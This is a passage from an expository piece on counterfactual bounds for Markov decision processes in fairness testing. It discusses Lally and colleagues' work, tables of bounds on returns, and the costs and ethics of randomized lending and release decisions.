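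Lally and colleagues usually narrow the range with two assumptions. Under one of them, counterfactual stability, a different action changes the outcome to another one only if it makes that other outcome relatively more likely. In the 60% example, the outcome probabilities are the same under release and detention, so the assumption implies that the decision changes nobody's behaviour and the backlash share is 0. With two possible outcomes, stability means that a decision never affects anyone in the opposite direction to its average effect. This assumption is unsafe in a fairness test meant to find people whom a decision harms even though it helps most others.

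In their tests, the two assumptions usually narrowed the ranges only a little, for example from an average width of 0.65 to 0.55 in one navigation task. But these averages exclude outcomes with an upper bound of zero, which is the bound stability gives to outcomes it rules out.

*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) also allows for errors in an MDP estimated from data. In another navigation task, it estimates the return of the best policy from runs of a poor one. The best policy's true expected return was 333.

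| Data used to estimate the MDP | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 runs | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 runs | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 runs | 241 | 389 |
| MDP known exactly | 249 | 387 |

More data moves the bounds toward 249 and 387 but can't narrow them beyond that, because the causal model is still unknown. If the MDP is known, however, the expected return of 333 can be calculated from it without a causal model. A fairness test that needs only expected benefits should therefore calculate them from the MDP, without estimating what would have happened in each past case.

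The bounds are more useful for explaining an individual result. Lally and colleagues also find the fewest past actions that would have to change to guarantee a better expected result under every model that fits. In one run that ended in a fire, changing one action would have avoided the fire in most cases, and changing two would have led to the goal in more than 60% of cases. A borrower could use a similar analysis to learn which refusals mattered, although Lally and colleagues tested theirs on navigation, medical treatment and aircraft.

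### Experimenting on people

The most direct way to obtain missing outcomes is to make some decisions at random. This guarantees overlap and rules out unrecorded causes, and in lending it can be fairly cheap near the cut-off. The table uses the payoffs from the two-round example to compare making 680 additional second-round loans, enough to reach 730, with refusing them.

| True repayment rate | Lender's gain or loss | Applicants' total benefit | Defaults |
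|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +68 | +748 | 204 |
| 65% | −34 | +646 | 238 |
| 60% | −136 | +544 | 272 |

At 60%, the lender loses 10% of the 1,360 it would have earned by refusing all 680 applicants. The applicants gain on average, but 272 of them default. The average gain also depends on the benefit function, and the same loans would leave the average borrower worse off if benefit were measured by the credit-score changes in Liu and colleagues' simulation.

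Randomizing release decisions is harder to justify. Releasing people at random can lead to crimes against people outside the experiment, and detaining people at random takes away the freedom of some who may be harmless. A less intrusive design is to randomize whether the judge receives a risk score, as in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. But if judges detain everyone with certain features whether or not they see the score, we can't learn from the experiment how those people would behave if released.

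A lender could also approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. At 5%, it would need 14,600 such applicants to make 730 loans, and at 1% it would need 73,000. A smaller share limits losses and defaults but leaves qualified people without loans for longer while the lender collects evidence. The lender would have to continue the random approvals after reaching 730 loans, because repayment rates can change and without these approvals it would have no new data on the people it refuses.
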